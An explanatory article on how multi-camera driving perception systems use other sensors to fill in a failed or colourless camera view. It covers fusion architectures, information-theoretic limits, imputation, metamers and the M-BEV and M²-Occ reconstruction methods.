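# Cross-sensor inference in multi-camera perception: what one sensor can recover from others, and how it fails

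## Cameras, fusion and the ways a sensor loses information

Multi-camera perception is the branch of computer vision that builds a single description of a scene from several cameras viewing it at the same time. Self-driving cars are its best-documented application. Most of these cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures it with radio waves. Each kind of sensor is called a modality. Fusion combines the outputs of all these sensors into one estimate of the scene.

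Sensors that observe the same scene produce related outputs, and a machine can learn how they are related. If one camera stops working, the other sensors' outputs may be enough to reconstruct part of what it would have shown. Cross-sensor inference means using the outputs of other sensors to compute what one sensor would have reported, or how its output should be interpreted. The result is a filled-in output, whereas a measured output comes from the sensor's own contact with the scene. How much to trust a filled-in output depends a good deal on how the system combines its sensors, so the hardware and the processing come first.

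### A surround-view rig

Much of the research uses *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of a thousand 20-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore by two small electric cars of the same type. Each car had six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. The cameras recorded edges, colour and lighting, but an image gives only indirect evidence of distance. The LiDAR located points to within about 2 cm at ranges up to 70 m, but sparsely. The radars measured speed directly and reached up to 250 m, but their returns were sparser still. Only the cameras recorded colour. *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception* (Li, Sima and colleagues, 2022) names traffic lights as a road element that LiDAR methods cannot recognise because they lack colour information.

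The front and side cameras each have a 70° field of view and point 55° apart, so adjacent ones overlap by 15°. The rear camera has a 110° field of view. The six fields of view add up to 460°, so, ignoring the short distances between the lenses, 100° of the circle around the car is covered by two cameras and the other 260° by only one. In most directions, only one camera can see a pedestrian beside the car. If that camera fails, the LiDAR and perhaps a radar still register the pedestrian, but no other image contains them.

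### One frame through the system

Scale AI, which labelled the dataset, lists the cameras' raw format as Bayer, with one byte per pixel. In a Bayer sensor, a mosaic of filters lets each pixel record only red, green or blue light, and software estimates the two missing values from the surrounding pixels. So even a working colour camera computes two thirds of its colour values from its own measurements.

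*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known design for the steps that follow. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into features, which are numbers that represent edges, textures and parts of objects. BEVFusion shrinks each image to 256 by 704 pixels and extracts a 32 by 88 grid of feature vectors. A separate encoder extracts features from the LiDAR points.

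The camera features then have to go somewhere in space, and here the system runs into a difficulty, since a pixel fixes a direction but no distance. BEVFusion uses a solution from Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. For each image location the network predicts a feature vector **c** and a set of probabilities α over possible distances. It then places a copy of the vector at every distance *d* along the line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance:

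**c**_d = α_d **c**

If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a distance of 20 m and 0.3 to 21 m, the point at 20 m receives the vector at 70% strength and the point at 21 m receives it at 30%. If the network can't estimate the distance at all, it spreads the vector evenly along the ray. BEVFusion uses 118 distances between 1 and 60 m, which produces about two million points per frame with six cameras.

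The system uses geometric calibration, the record of each camera's position, orientation and lens projection, to assign each of these points to a cell in a shared top-down grid called the bird's-eye view (BEV). It adds up the features that land in the same cell and discards height. The LiDAR features go into a matching grid, and BEVFusion stacks the two. Further layers then mix each cell with its neighbours, partly to compensate for features that a wrong distance estimate put slightly out of place. The last layers, the task heads, produce a heat map of likely object centres for each category, along with size, heading and velocity. The final output is a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence.

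### Where the outputs meet

BEVFusion fuses features. Engineers can also fuse earlier, on raw data, or later, on final decisions. This choice determines how early one sensor can affect what the system attributes to another.

With decision fusion, a detector runs on each image separately and a rule merges the resulting lists of detections. Caesar and colleagues built their image baseline this way, keeping the most confident box where boxes from different cameras coincided. In *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Unger, Gosala and colleagues (2023) note that a lorry spanning two images appears whole in neither, and that a hand-written rule has to resolve contradictory predictions where views overlap. But each camera's list is complete before the lists are merged, so an engineer can always look up what the detector found in that camera's image.

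Raw-data fusion is at the other end. A system might project LiDAR distances into the image, so that some pixels have both colour and distance, and feed the result to one network. The network then combines the two sensors' data from its first layer on. A related method instead adds image information to the LiDAR points. Liu and colleagues object that this discards most of the image, because with a 32-beam LiDAR fewer than 5% of the camera features match a LiDAR point.

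In feature fusion the influence starts at an identifiable step. Philion and Fidler's network processes every image in isolation until it adds the features into the shared grid. From there on a cell in an overlap zone holds a sum, with no record of which camera contributed what. The layers after that spread information between cells, including from ground that only one camera covers into ground that only its neighbour covers. (Unger and colleagues call any fusion inside the model "early" and the merging of finished outputs "late", so the word "early" in this literature need not mean raw data.)

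Philion and Fidler showed this effect by removing one camera at a time. Each time, the network's predictions became fuzzier in the region that camera had covered. Without the front camera, the network still extended the lane and the drivable area ahead of the car, and it drew the body of a vehicle with only one corner visible in a neighbouring image. The ordinary fusion layers filled in these missing parts, without a separate module for rebuilding lost views.

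### The scores

Four scores recur in the experiments. Mean average precision (mAP) counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre. It summarises how many real objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are false, averaged over object categories and over distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurate the matched boxes are, measured by their average errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing.

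NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

Intersection over union (IoU) scores predictions of maps and occupied space. It divides the area or volume shared by the prediction and the ground truth by the area or volume covered by at least one of them. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this score over categories. All four metrics range from 0 to 1, and papers often report them as percentages.

NDS can understate a failure. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, removed all of BEVFusion's LiDAR points outside the forward 90°. Its mAP fell 89%, from 0.685 to 0.079, while its NDS fell only from 0.714 to 0.334. By the NDS formula, about 0.29 of the remaining 0.33 came from the box quality of the few objects the system still found.

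### Kinds of loss

A degraded sensor is still part of the system but measures less than intended, or nothing. The simplest case is a dead camera. Philion and Fidler found that losing the rear camera of the nuScenes rig reduced accuracy more than losing any other, as expected given its wider view. Xie and colleagues switched off two, four or five of the six cameras in their benchmark. The camera-only detector DETR3D kept 68% of its NDS on average, which probably overstates its robustness, given the arithmetic above. The mIoU of TPVFormer, which labels occupied space, fell from 0.52 to 0.27.

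Dirt, water or motion can remove detail from the image while the camera keeps running. DETR3D kept 63% of its NDS under motion blur, slightly less than it kept under the camera failures. Darkness and snow can also remove detail, though the cause is outside the sensor. Weather can also affect several modalities at once. Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of their camera-LiDAR tests because both can disturb the LiDAR as well.

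A camera image can lose colour but keep shape and brightness. One of the benchmark's eight corruptions causes a partial loss by storing each colour value in fewer bits, and DETR3D kept 75% of its score under it. None of the eight removes colour completely.

Calibration and timing errors can put objects in the wrong place even when every pixel is right. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 m away moves sideways by almost 90 cm on the map, nearly two cells of the half-metre grid that Philion and Fidler used. BEVFusion computes in advance which cell each image location feeds, assuming the calibration will hold, so a turned camera keeps sending sharp evidence to the wrong cells. Delay has a similar effect. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) calculate in *nuScenes Revisited* that at 10 m/s, each millisecond of offset between camera and LiDAR shifts a point by about 1 cm. They put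 the offsets in nuScenes at 5 ms or less, which is harmless. At that speed, a camera running at 12 frames a second that falls one frame behind would shift the point by more than 80 cm.

A sensor can also be compromised, meaning that an adversary partly or wholly determines its output. It may show no sign of damage, and its errors occur where the adversary wants them.

How well a system handles a loss depends heavily on whether it can detect it. When a cable fails, the frames stop and the software can register an error. It can also identify a late frame by its timestamp, if the clock is right. The system can then exclude the camera from fusion. Other losses produce data that looks ordinary. Even a dead camera can do this. Xie and colleagues simulated complete camera failure in fused models by setting every pixel to zero, which a network that receives no warning processes as a picture of a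 very dark night. Using such data can be worse than having none. BEVFusion with darkened images and intact LiDAR scored an NDS of 0.679, against 0.693 for a version that used LiDAR only.

A system must therefore detect some losses for itself, and simple checks miss a lot. Motion blur was damaging but hardly changed the overall distribution of pixel values, so a monitor that tracked only brightness and contrast statistics could easily pass a blurred camera as healthy. Comparing sensors works better. Fong and colleagues check calibration by projecting LiDAR points from stationary objects into the camera image and seeing whether the outlines coincide, and they check timing the same way with moving objects. But sensors can disagree when nothing is wrong. Some nuScenes users reported synchronisation faults, and most of the examples turned out to be parallax, the difference in view between two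 sensors mounted in different places. In some cases timing, calibration, localisation and parallax combined in ways that made the root cause hard to identify, even for people who could examine the recordings at leisure.

### Three cameras and a red light

Suppose three cameras, A, B and C, point at the same traffic signal, and C has lost colour. This could not happen on the nuScenes car, where at most two cameras cover any direction, but Unger and colleagues describe typical rigs that add four fisheye cameras to several ordinary ones and so have more overlap. A and B record a red lamp, while C records a grey image of a housing with three lamps, the top one bright.

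Little else on the car can help. LiDAR does not register colour. According to Fong and colleagues, the nuScenes map records where the traffic signals stand and which lanes they govern. Human annotators added the signals' live state later, in an extension called OpenLane-V2. The bird's-eye view is also poorly suited to reading signals, because three vertically stacked lamps fall into the same ground cell. Systems usually read signals in the camera's perspective view.

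If seeing red means measuring that the light is red, C cannot see red. Its pixels record only brightness, and no later processing can turn them into a measurement of colour. The system might still attach the label "red" to C's picture in two ways.

One way to recover the colour is to infer it at run time. The system uses calibration to match the bright lamp in C's image to the lamp that A and B record as red, then labels it red in C. That label is filled in from A and B, so it depends on what they record at that moment.

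The other happens in training. Engineers label many grey images from C with the colour that A and B recorded, and train a network to predict the label from the grey image alone. The network can learn that a bright top lamp in such a housing goes with "red". It can then report a red signal from C's image without data from A or B, and may be right nearly every time on signals built like those in its training data. In this sense C can use the category, but the network detects an arrangement of lamps that has gone together with red. A signal with its lamps in another order could therefore cause an error even when A and B read the colour correctly.

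Covering A and B distinguishes a label inferred at run time from a learned category, because only the learned category remains. A fused network may well use both routes at once, in which case its confidence in "red" would drop but not reach zero.

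## What other sensors can and cannot restore

When a camera goes blind or loses colour, the system lacks some fact about the current scene, such as a lamp's colour or whether a pedestrian is present. Whether the other sensors can supply that fact depends on how their readings relate to it.

Sometimes another sensor measures the information that one sensor lacks at the same moment. Cameras A and B record the red lamp that C shows as grey, so the system only has to establish that all three images contain the same lamp. Errors of calibration, timing or parallax can cause a wrong match, but the colour itself comes from a measurement.

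Sometimes the other sensors measure only something that correlates with the fact. The top lamp on a signal is usually the red one, and an object with the outline of a lorry in the LiDAR points is usually a lorry. The system can then do better than chance, as long as the correlation from the training data holds in the present scene.

Sometimes none of the remaining sensors can detect what the failed one would have. Suppose the rear camera fails while a car behind is flashing its indicator. The LiDAR measures the car's shape and the radar measures its speed, but neither detects the flashing lamp. Until the car begins to turn, the system can only use how often following cars signal to estimate whether this one is signalling.

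A single lost view can contain facts of all three kinds. Philion and Fidler's network drew a vehicle without its front camera. A neighbouring camera had measured one corner of the vehicle, and the network inferred the rest from what vehicles usually look like. A pedestrian visible only to the front camera would have been absent from the network's input.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory turns these distinctions into quantities. A signal that is equally likely to be red or green holds one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between a reading X and a fact Y is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

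I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before the reading, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after it. For the signal, I(X; Y) is 1 bit if the reading always determines the colour, and 0 if the reading is independent of it.

Now let Z be something that a computer calculates from X, with no other access to Y. The data processing inequality, which Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, take as their starting point, is

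I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof is short. There are two ways to divide up the information that X and Z together carry about Y:

I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z)

The computer made Z from X, so Z adds no information about Y once we have X, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(Z; Y) can't be larger than I(X; Y).

In a camera rig, Y is the colour of the lamp, X is all the data from the remaining sensors, and Z is the filled-in image. X is the reconstruction network's only input from the scene, so Z can't contain more information about the lamp's colour than X does. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, when there are two categories to choose between, the best possible classifier makes at least as many errors on Z as on X, where "best possible" means that it always picks the more probable category given its input.

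The filled-in image also reflects what the network learned from earlier scenes, such as which lamp is usually red. If T stands for everything the network learned in training, the accurate statement is therefore I(Z; Y | X, T) = 0. Someone who has both the current readings and T learns nothing more about this scene from the filled-in image. This also holds for generative models, because the random numbers they add to produce sharp detail are unrelated to the lamp.

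Another reading can overcome this limit, but a larger reconstruction network can't. The reading can come from an additional sensor or from an earlier frame, such as a colour image that C took a second before it failed.

### How processing can still help

The inequality assumes an ideal user of X, and real detectors are far from ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with an opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without that computing power gets nothing from it. The paper therefore defines usable information, which counts only what a given family of models can extract. Computation can increase this quantity. *Data Checklist* (2024), which works with the same quantity, explains that processing makes existing information more usable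 but creates none, so the original inequality still holds. The 2020 paper overstates the result when it describes it as invalidating the data processing inequality.

Turgeman and Tirer model two categories whose measurements scatter around two centres in a space of many dimensions. A classifier estimates the centres from a limited number of training examples and assigns each new measurement to the category whose estimated centre is nearer. Before classification, a processing step projects the measurements onto fewer dimensions while keeping the full distance between the centres. With equal numbers of training examples per category, their formula gives a lower error with the projection than without it for any finite training set.

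When category centres are four standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions and each category has ten training examples, the formula gives an error of about 30% on the raw measurements and about 10% after a projection onto 100 dimensions. A classifier that knew the true centres would have an error of 2.3% in both cases. The projection therefore helped by removing noise that the classifier had too few examples to learn to ignore, not by adding information about the category.

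A network with fixed weights also has trouble with inputs unlike those in its training. Turgeman and Tirer set this situation aside because they consider it obvious that processing helps when it brings the input closer to the training data, but it is the usual situation in a rig with a failed camera. A filled-in view that resembles an ordinary image might protect a fused network from the harm that darkened images did to BEVFusion, though only experiments can show how much a given network gains.

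### Guessing values and then predicting from them

Statisticians call this problem imputation, which means replacing missing entries in a table with guesses. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that the quality of the guesses hardly matters for prediction if the learner is flexible enough and has enough data. Under those conditions, almost any smooth rule for filling in the gaps allows the learner to reach the best possible prediction, whatever caused the gaps.

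The proof is geometric. A row of three numbers is a point in space. If the third number is missing and a rule computes it from the other two, all the completed rows lie on one surface. Rows missing a different number lie on a different surface, and for almost all rules the surfaces meet only along lines. The learner can therefore use a point's position to identify which number the rule filled in, and apply a separate prediction rule to each surface.

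The filled-in value can even be a constant. Xie and colleagues, for example, used an all-black image to represent a dead camera in their tests, and a flexible network trained on enough such examples could learn to treat that image as "no camera".

A network that engineers trained only on complete data is in a different position. Le Morvan and colleagues show that even a perfect guess followed by a perfect predictor can give the wrong answer. Their example is a quantity that equals x₁² + x₂², where both variables have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. If x₂ is missing, its best estimate is ρx₁, and the predictor returns x₁² + ρ²x₁². The correct average is

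x₁² + ρ²x₁² + (1 − ρ²)

The last term is the uncertainty about x₂ that remains after x₁ is known. A single guess for x₂ leaves this term out, so with a correlation of 0.6, even the best guess makes the prediction too low by 0.64 on average.

The error generally depends on how uncertain the missing value is and how sharply the predictor curves. It is zero if the predictor is linear and small if the guess is nearly certain. An object detector is strongly nonlinear. Suppose a hidden vehicle is equally likely to be in the left or right lane. Its average position is on the line between them, where it almost certainly isn't, and a planner that computes collision risk from that position may treat both lanes as clear.

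Retraining the predictor on filled-in values removes much of this error. In theory this can take many examples, because the best predictor for such values usually has sudden jumps that are hard to approximate. But in simulations by Le Morvan and colleagues, with 50 variables, half of all entries missing and 100,000 training examples, a network trained on ideal guesses came close to the best possible prediction in every setting. Of the practical methods that filled in the gaps before predicting, the most accurate was one that trained both steps together. The data were artificial tables, so the effect sizes may not carry over to images, but the result favours training the reconstruction and the detector together.

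In some simulations, whether an entry was missing depended on its value, and predictions improved markedly when the learner also received a mask, a list of flags showing which entries were missing. According to *Imputation for prediction* (2024), statisticians generally assume that naturally occurring gaps are of this kind. Camera failures also often depend on what the camera would have recorded. For example, low sun blinds a camera that faces it, so the failure is evidence about the direction and the light. If the system fills in the image and drops the flag, it may lose that evidence.

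### The traffic signal in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how measurement and correlation combine. Camera C has lost colour, and the signal it sees is equally likely to be red or green. In 80% of cases, a colour camera also sees the signal and identifies its colour. In the other 20%, only C sees it, and inferring the colour from the brightness and position of the lit lamp gives the right answer 70% of the time.

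| Situation | Share of cases | Right colour | Right colour if the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour camera also sees the signal | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Only C sees the signal | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| All cases | 100% | 94% | 86% |

The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. The information comes out differently. A guess that is right 70% of the time leaves 0.88 of the original bit of uncertainty, so it supplies only 0.12 bit. On average the system recovers

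0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.82 bit

Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the colour camera. Without cues from brightness and position, the system would have to guess in the 20%, with even odds of being right, and its overall accuracy would still be 90%.

The figure of 0.82 also assumes that the system keeps track of whether each colour was measured or guessed. If it passes on only "red" or "green", the next component receives a label that is right 94% of the time but carries only about 0.67 bit, because nothing marks which labels are guesses. Adding a flag that marks them restores the missing 0.15 bit, for the same reason that the mask helped in the imputation experiments.

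When the cue reverses, for instance in a town that mounts its lamps in the opposite order, overall accuracy falls to 86%, which a tester might attribute to a hard batch of recordings. But accuracy on the signals that only C captures falls to 30%, worse than a coin toss. An average over all signals would largely hide this drop, so testers need to score those signals separately.

The reversal leaves the information in C's image unchanged, so someone who knew about it could swap every answer and be right 70% of the time again. The network fails because the rule it learned no longer holds, which is a common hazard of learned shortcuts. A network that still assigns a probability of 0.7 to the colour that is now usually wrong does more harm than one that assigns 0.5 to each colour.

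A real rig may have much less overlap than the example assumes. On the nuScenes car, two cameras' views overlap in only 28% of directions. If signals appeared evenly in all directions, the same calculation would give 78% accuracy and about 0.36 bit.

### Different spectra, same reading

A red lamp and a green lamp can produce the same reading on camera C if their brightness is right. Physically different surfaces or lights that produce the same reading on a given sensor are called metamers. Colour cameras have metamers too, because they reduce the whole spectrum of light to three numbers.

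*Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two red peppers, one real and one fake. At two sample points, a camera records red, green and blue values of 86, 21, 10 for one pepper and 86, 21, 8 for the other, but the peppers' spectra differ substantially in the red range. A neural network trained to estimate spectra from colour images predicted almost the same spectrum for both peppers, and both predictions were wrong.

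Networks of this kind had achieved very good scores in public competitions. Fu and colleagues suspected that the test images contained too few metamers to reveal the problem, so they made their own. Their data divided the light between 400 and 700 nm into 31 narrow bands. A camera's sensitivity to each band determines how a spectrum S becomes a colour reading, and it also allows one to split S into two parts:

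S = S\* + B

S\* is the part that determines the reading. B, the "metameric black", contributes nothing to it. Since the camera turns 31 numbers into 3, a spectrum can vary in 28 independent ways without changing its colour. Fu and colleagues generated new spectra by scaling B:

S′ = S\* + αB

With α = 1 this is the original spectrum, and with α = 0 it is S\* alone. Some computed spectra contained negative values, which are physically impossible, so the researchers set those values to zero and recalculated the colours of the affected pixels.

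They tested 17 published networks on the original images and on the metamers with α = 0. Their most informative measure was the angle between the predicted and true spectra, which is zero if the two have the same shape. For the network MST-L, the average angle rose from about 7° to 33°. All 17 networks averaged between 31° and 34° on the metamers. A more common measure, the root mean square error, rose only from 0.055 to 0.090 for MST-L, so a tester who relied on it could have missed much of the failure.

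This first experiment doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because Fu and colleagues had simulated a realistic lens, which made the images of two metamers slightly different, and the networks had never learned to use the difference. For the decisive test, they removed the lens effects and the noise and retrained the networks with metamers included. They paired each original spectrum with a fixed metamer (α = 0) in one version and varied α at random between −1 and 2 in the other. They then tested the networks on originals and metamers together.

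Without metamers in training or testing, MST-L had an average angular error of about 5°. With them, the error was 17° in the fixed version and 15° in the random one, and the other networks did similarly badly. Training could not remove this error because the network received the same image for both members of a pair, and so gave the same answer to both. If the two true spectra are 30° apart, the errors of any single answer must add up to at least 30°, or 15° on average. More training examples can change how the error is divided between the two spectra, but they can't bring the total below 30°.

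Chromatic aberration did help, because it creates a physical difference between the images. A simple lens focuses different wavelengths slightly differently, so colours spread a little into neighbouring pixels. Camera makers try to suppress this effect, but Fu and colleagues put it back and retrained one network, MST++, with random metamers. On three further datasets, the network's average angle fell from 22° to 10°, from 14° to 5° and from 13° to 6°. Aberration without metamers in training didn't help, because training didn't then require the network to use such small differences.

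Metamers are fairly rare in everyday scenes, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, so a network that guesses spectra from colours and shapes will often be right. But people use spectral cameras mainly to tell apart things that look alike, such as blood and red paint, and the guess fails in those cases. The learned correlations also generalise poorly to other datasets. When Fu and colleagues trained MST++ on one dataset and tested it on another, its average angle was 21°, compared with 3° for a version trained on the second dataset.

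### Colour from cameras that record none

By the same algebra, several black-and-white cameras can restore colour only if their sensitivities to colour differ. One grey camera gives one brightness value per point. A second camera with identical sensitivity gives the same value again, which only reduces noise. If the second camera has a red filter, a red lamp stays bright in its image while a green one goes dark, so the two readings together distinguish the lamps even though neither camera records colour.

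In *Recovering Color from Black and White Photographs*, Olsen, Gold and colleagues recover colour from historical photographs taken with different films and filters. They split the sensitivity of each colour channel into two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the sensitivities of the available films and filters, so the same weighted sum of the grey values gives its contribution exactly. The second cannot be formed from those sensitivities, so the photographs contain no direct measurement of it. The researchers estimate its most likely contribution, along with the expected error, by comparing the grey values with a library of known light spectra.

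The tests used simulated photographs of scenes whose full spectrum was known. Two pictures on the same film, one taken through a blue filter, were enough to recover roughly correct colours in many places. The measured part alone often lacked reds and oranges, which makes sense, since a blue filter separates blue from other colours but not red from green. The library restored many of these colours.

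The correction's success depended on how well the library matched the scene. Spectra from a sunlit building helped with a barn door, though the materials are only roughly similar. When the library contained only green foliage, the correction could make the colours worse. Within one picture, a blue may therefore follow from the measurements while an orange beside it comes mostly from the library. The expected error was often a fairly accurate guide to the actual error, and it can serve as a warning if the system stores it with the colour.

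Recovering colour from infrared is harder to classify. In *Deep learning to enable color vision in the dark*, Browne, Deyneka and colleagues (2022) lit printed photographs of faces with three near-infrared wavelengths (718, 777 and 807 nm) and trained networks to predict how the prints looked in visible light. They used 140 images for training, 40 for validation and 20 for testing. The best networks produced convincing colour pictures.

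All the prints came from an office printer with cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. At 718 nm, the cyan ink reflected about 10% of the light, the magenta 70% and the yellow 90%. Cyan ink looks cyan because it absorbs red light, and its absorption evidently continues just beyond the visible range. The three infrared readings therefore gave considerable information about which inks were on the paper, and the inks determined the colour. To that extent, the readings were an indirect measurement of colour, based on a relation that holds for this printer.

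Browne and colleagues concluded that the prediction of high-resolution images depended more on the training images (the "training context") than on the spectral signatures of the inks. Consistent with this, a simple linear model with the same three infrared readings failed to reproduce the colours, while networks that could recognise larger patterns succeeded. But inks mix on paper in ways that a linear model may not capture, so its failure doesn't rule out a large contribution from the inks. The networks also did better with three wavelengths than with one, which suggests that they made real use of spectral differences.

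The image scores don't settle the question either. The main one, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means they are more similar. It was 87 for the best network, 141 for a network without adversarial training (in which a second network tries to spot generated images) and 181 for the linear model. Human graders also ranked the linear model last, but they judged overall resemblance, so a face with convincing skin could rank well even if its tie was the wrong colour. The test images were also faces from the same printer as the training images. Testing the network on a face printed with green skin would separate the two explanations. The network would show green skin if it had relied on the inks, and an ordinary complexion if it had relied on what faces usually look like.

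What the network learned from printed inks does not carry over to other materials. The researchers hope to use the method in eye surgery, where bright visible light can damage the retina, but Physics World's *Machine learning creates full-colour images from infrared cameras* (2022) points out that retinal tissue reflects infrared differently from the prints. The network could learn how infrared relates to colour in retinal tissue from new training images. But if two tissues differ in colour and reflect all three wavelengths equally, they are metamers for the infrared camera, and the surgeon would see both in whichever colour was more common in training.

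## Rebuilding a missing camera view from its neighbours

When the rear camera of the nuScenes car fails, its two neighbours still cover 20° at each edge of its 110° view, but no other camera covers the 70° in between. A system can leave this gap empty or compute features for the missing view from the working cameras. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for computing these features, and later systems have built on it.

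The rebuilt view can bring in knowledge from training and give the detector an input it handles better than a blank, but it can't add information about the current scene.

### M-BEV step by step

M-BEV extends an existing detector. It rebuilds the missing view's features directly, because rebuilding the image first would mean running the encoder on invented pixels to get those features.

During training, M-BEV hides whole camera views at random. The number of hidden views changes between epochs, so the network is trained on many kinds of failure. The detector uses two successive frames, and M-BEV hides both frames of a chosen view to imitate a camera that stopped working some time earlier.

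It then assembles a rough substitute for each hidden view. Suppose the front camera is missing. The right edge of the front-left camera's view covers roughly the same directions as the left edge of the missing view, so M-BEV copies the features from there and averages them over the two frames. It fills the opposite edge from the front-right camera in the same way. The middle gets placeholder tokens, which are vectors that the network learns in training and that start out the same in every scene. The substitute is

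**V** = [**F**_left(right edge), **V**_mask(middle), **F**_right(left edge)]

If a neighbouring camera is also missing, placeholders fill that edge too. In the version that scored best, placeholders took up 76% of the width and each neighbour supplied 12%. Varying the placeholder share from 60% to 80% made little difference, with the average mAP with one camera missing staying between 34.7 and 35.0.

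Next, a decoder turns the substitute into rebuilt features **U**:

**U** = Decoder(**V** + **P**)

**P** is a code that marks each position in the view. The decoder has four transformer layers, in which every position can use information from every other, so the edges can influence the middle. If a kerb appears at both the left and right edges, the decoder can learn to continue it across the gap.

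In the first stage of training, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to reproduce **F**, the features that the encoder computed from the hidden camera's real images. The penalty is the distance between the two:

L_rec = ‖**F** − **U**‖₂

In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the whole system also trains on its actual task:

L_total = L_det + 0.05 L_rec

L_det penalises wrong categories and badly placed boxes. The small weight on the reconstruction error keeps detection the main goal. When all cameras work, the system skips the decoder. When a camera is missing, the decoder adds a delay, which Chen and colleagues give as 0.6 ms in one place and about 6 ms in another.

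### The rear camera on two detectors

The best-known result is for PETRv2, a camera-only detector that adds 3D position encodings to its image features. Its mAP was 39.8% with all six cameras and 21.8% without the rear one. With the rear camera still missing, M-BEV raised mAP to 32.1%, recovering more than half of the loss.

This case is unusual, because M-BEV gained only 1.8 to 3.7 points on the same detector when one of the other five cameras was missing. Chen and colleagues also added M-BEV to BEVStereo, a detector that estimates distances explicitly. BEVStereo's score fell from 34.4% to 23.7% without the rear camera, and M-BEV raised it only to 25.8%.

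The position errors suggest why the two detectors differ. When PETRv2 lost the rear camera, the average position error of its matched boxes rose from 0.75 m to 1.02 m. This average excludes missed objects, so the failure probably also shifted boxes in directions that other cameras still covered, though poor boxes at the edges of the gap may have contributed. M-BEV reduced the error to 0.73 m. BEVStereo's error rose only from 0.66 m to 0.68 m when the camera failed, so there was little added position error to correct. With M-BEV, both detectors scored about eight or nine points below their results with all cameras. A good part of the 10-point gain on PETRv2 may therefore have come from stopping the blank view from disturbing detection in the rest of the scene.

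### Masked training and reconstruction

M-BEV changes two things at once. It trains the detector on scenes with hidden views, and it supplies rebuilt features in their place. Chen and colleagues separated the two by testing PETRv2 with one randomly chosen camera missing:

| Version of PETRv2 | mAP |
|---|---|
| Untreated | 31.2% |
| With reconstruction, without fine-tuning | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned with masked views, without reconstruction | 33.7% |
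| Fine-tuned with masked views and reconstruction | 35.0% |
| Untreated, all six cameras working | 39.8% |

Losing a camera lowered the detector's score by 8.6 points. Training with masked views recovered 2.5 of those points and reconstruction another 1.3, leaving a loss of 4.8. Counted in this order, about two thirds of the improvement came from training the detector to handle missing views and one third from rebuilding them.

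Reconstruction gained even less, only 0.1 point, when it was added to a detector that had never trained with it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gap between reconstruction and detection, since features that resemble the originals on average can still be unsuitable for detection. This fits the imputation results of Le Morvan and colleagues. The 1.3-point gain is therefore what reconstruction adds to a detector that has adapted to it.

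Even the 2.5 points credited to masked training may be slightly too high. With all cameras working, the fully trained system scored 40.4%, 0.6 points more than the original detector, even though no views were missing. Hiding views during training may improve the detector in general, or the extra training alone may have helped. The comparison doesn't include a version given the same extra training on complete views, so it can't separate these explanations.

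Masked training can also be useful on its own. *MIC-BEV* (2025), which describes a detector for roadside cameras, reports that hiding cameras at random during training made the detector more robust because it learned to rely on complementary views. This approach needs no additional module at run time.

How much reconstruction recovers also depends on what is in the gap. Chen and colleagues trained PETRv2 to mark out drivable ground, lanes and vehicles, and again removed one camera. The IoU for lanes fell from 46.2% to 41.1%, and M-BEV raised it to 45.1%, recovering about four fifths of the loss. For vehicles, it fell from 49.9% to 43.5%, and M-BEV raised it to only 45.6%, recovering about a third. A lane usually continues across the gap, so its visible ends are good evidence for the middle. The neighbouring views give much weaker evidence about a car entirely inside the gap. In the published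 examples, M-BEV detected vehicles near the overlaps, but small and distant objects in the middle remained hard to detect.

### M²-Occ and its typical features

Mapping the space around a car in 3D makes the gap more visible, because the system has to make a prediction for every part of that space. *M2-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to SurroundOcc and TPVFormer, two camera-only networks that divide the surroundings into small blocks called voxels. The networks predict whether each voxel is occupied and, if so, by what category of thing.

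The first half of M²-Occ is close to M-BEV. It copies the edges of the neighbouring views, puts a learned placeholder between them and uses a six-layer transformer decoder to rebuild the missing view's features. Its loss is the squared error averaged over only the hidden views, so reproducing the available views does not reduce it.

The second half is a memory of class prototypes. A prototype is a vector of typical features for one category, such as road or car. During training, M²-Occ computes the mean features **f̄**_k of all voxels of category *k* in each batch of examples and moves the prototype **m**_k a tenth of the way towards them:

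**m**_k(new) = 0.9 **m**_k(old) + 0.1 **f̄**_k

At run time, the network first makes a provisional estimate of the probability P(k) of each category for a voxel with features **x**. It then adds the prototypes in proportion:

**x**′ = **x** + Σ_k P(k) **m**_k

If the provisional estimate is 70% road and 30% pavement, the voxel receives 0.7 of the typical road features and 0.3 of the typical pavement features. Where the rebuilt features are faint or blurred, these added features can outweigh them. The addition's only information about the present scene comes from the provisional estimate, so it can sharpen a correct estimate or reinforce a wrong one. A more elaborate version stores several prototypes per category, for instance for different kinds of lorry, and weights them by their similarity to **x**.

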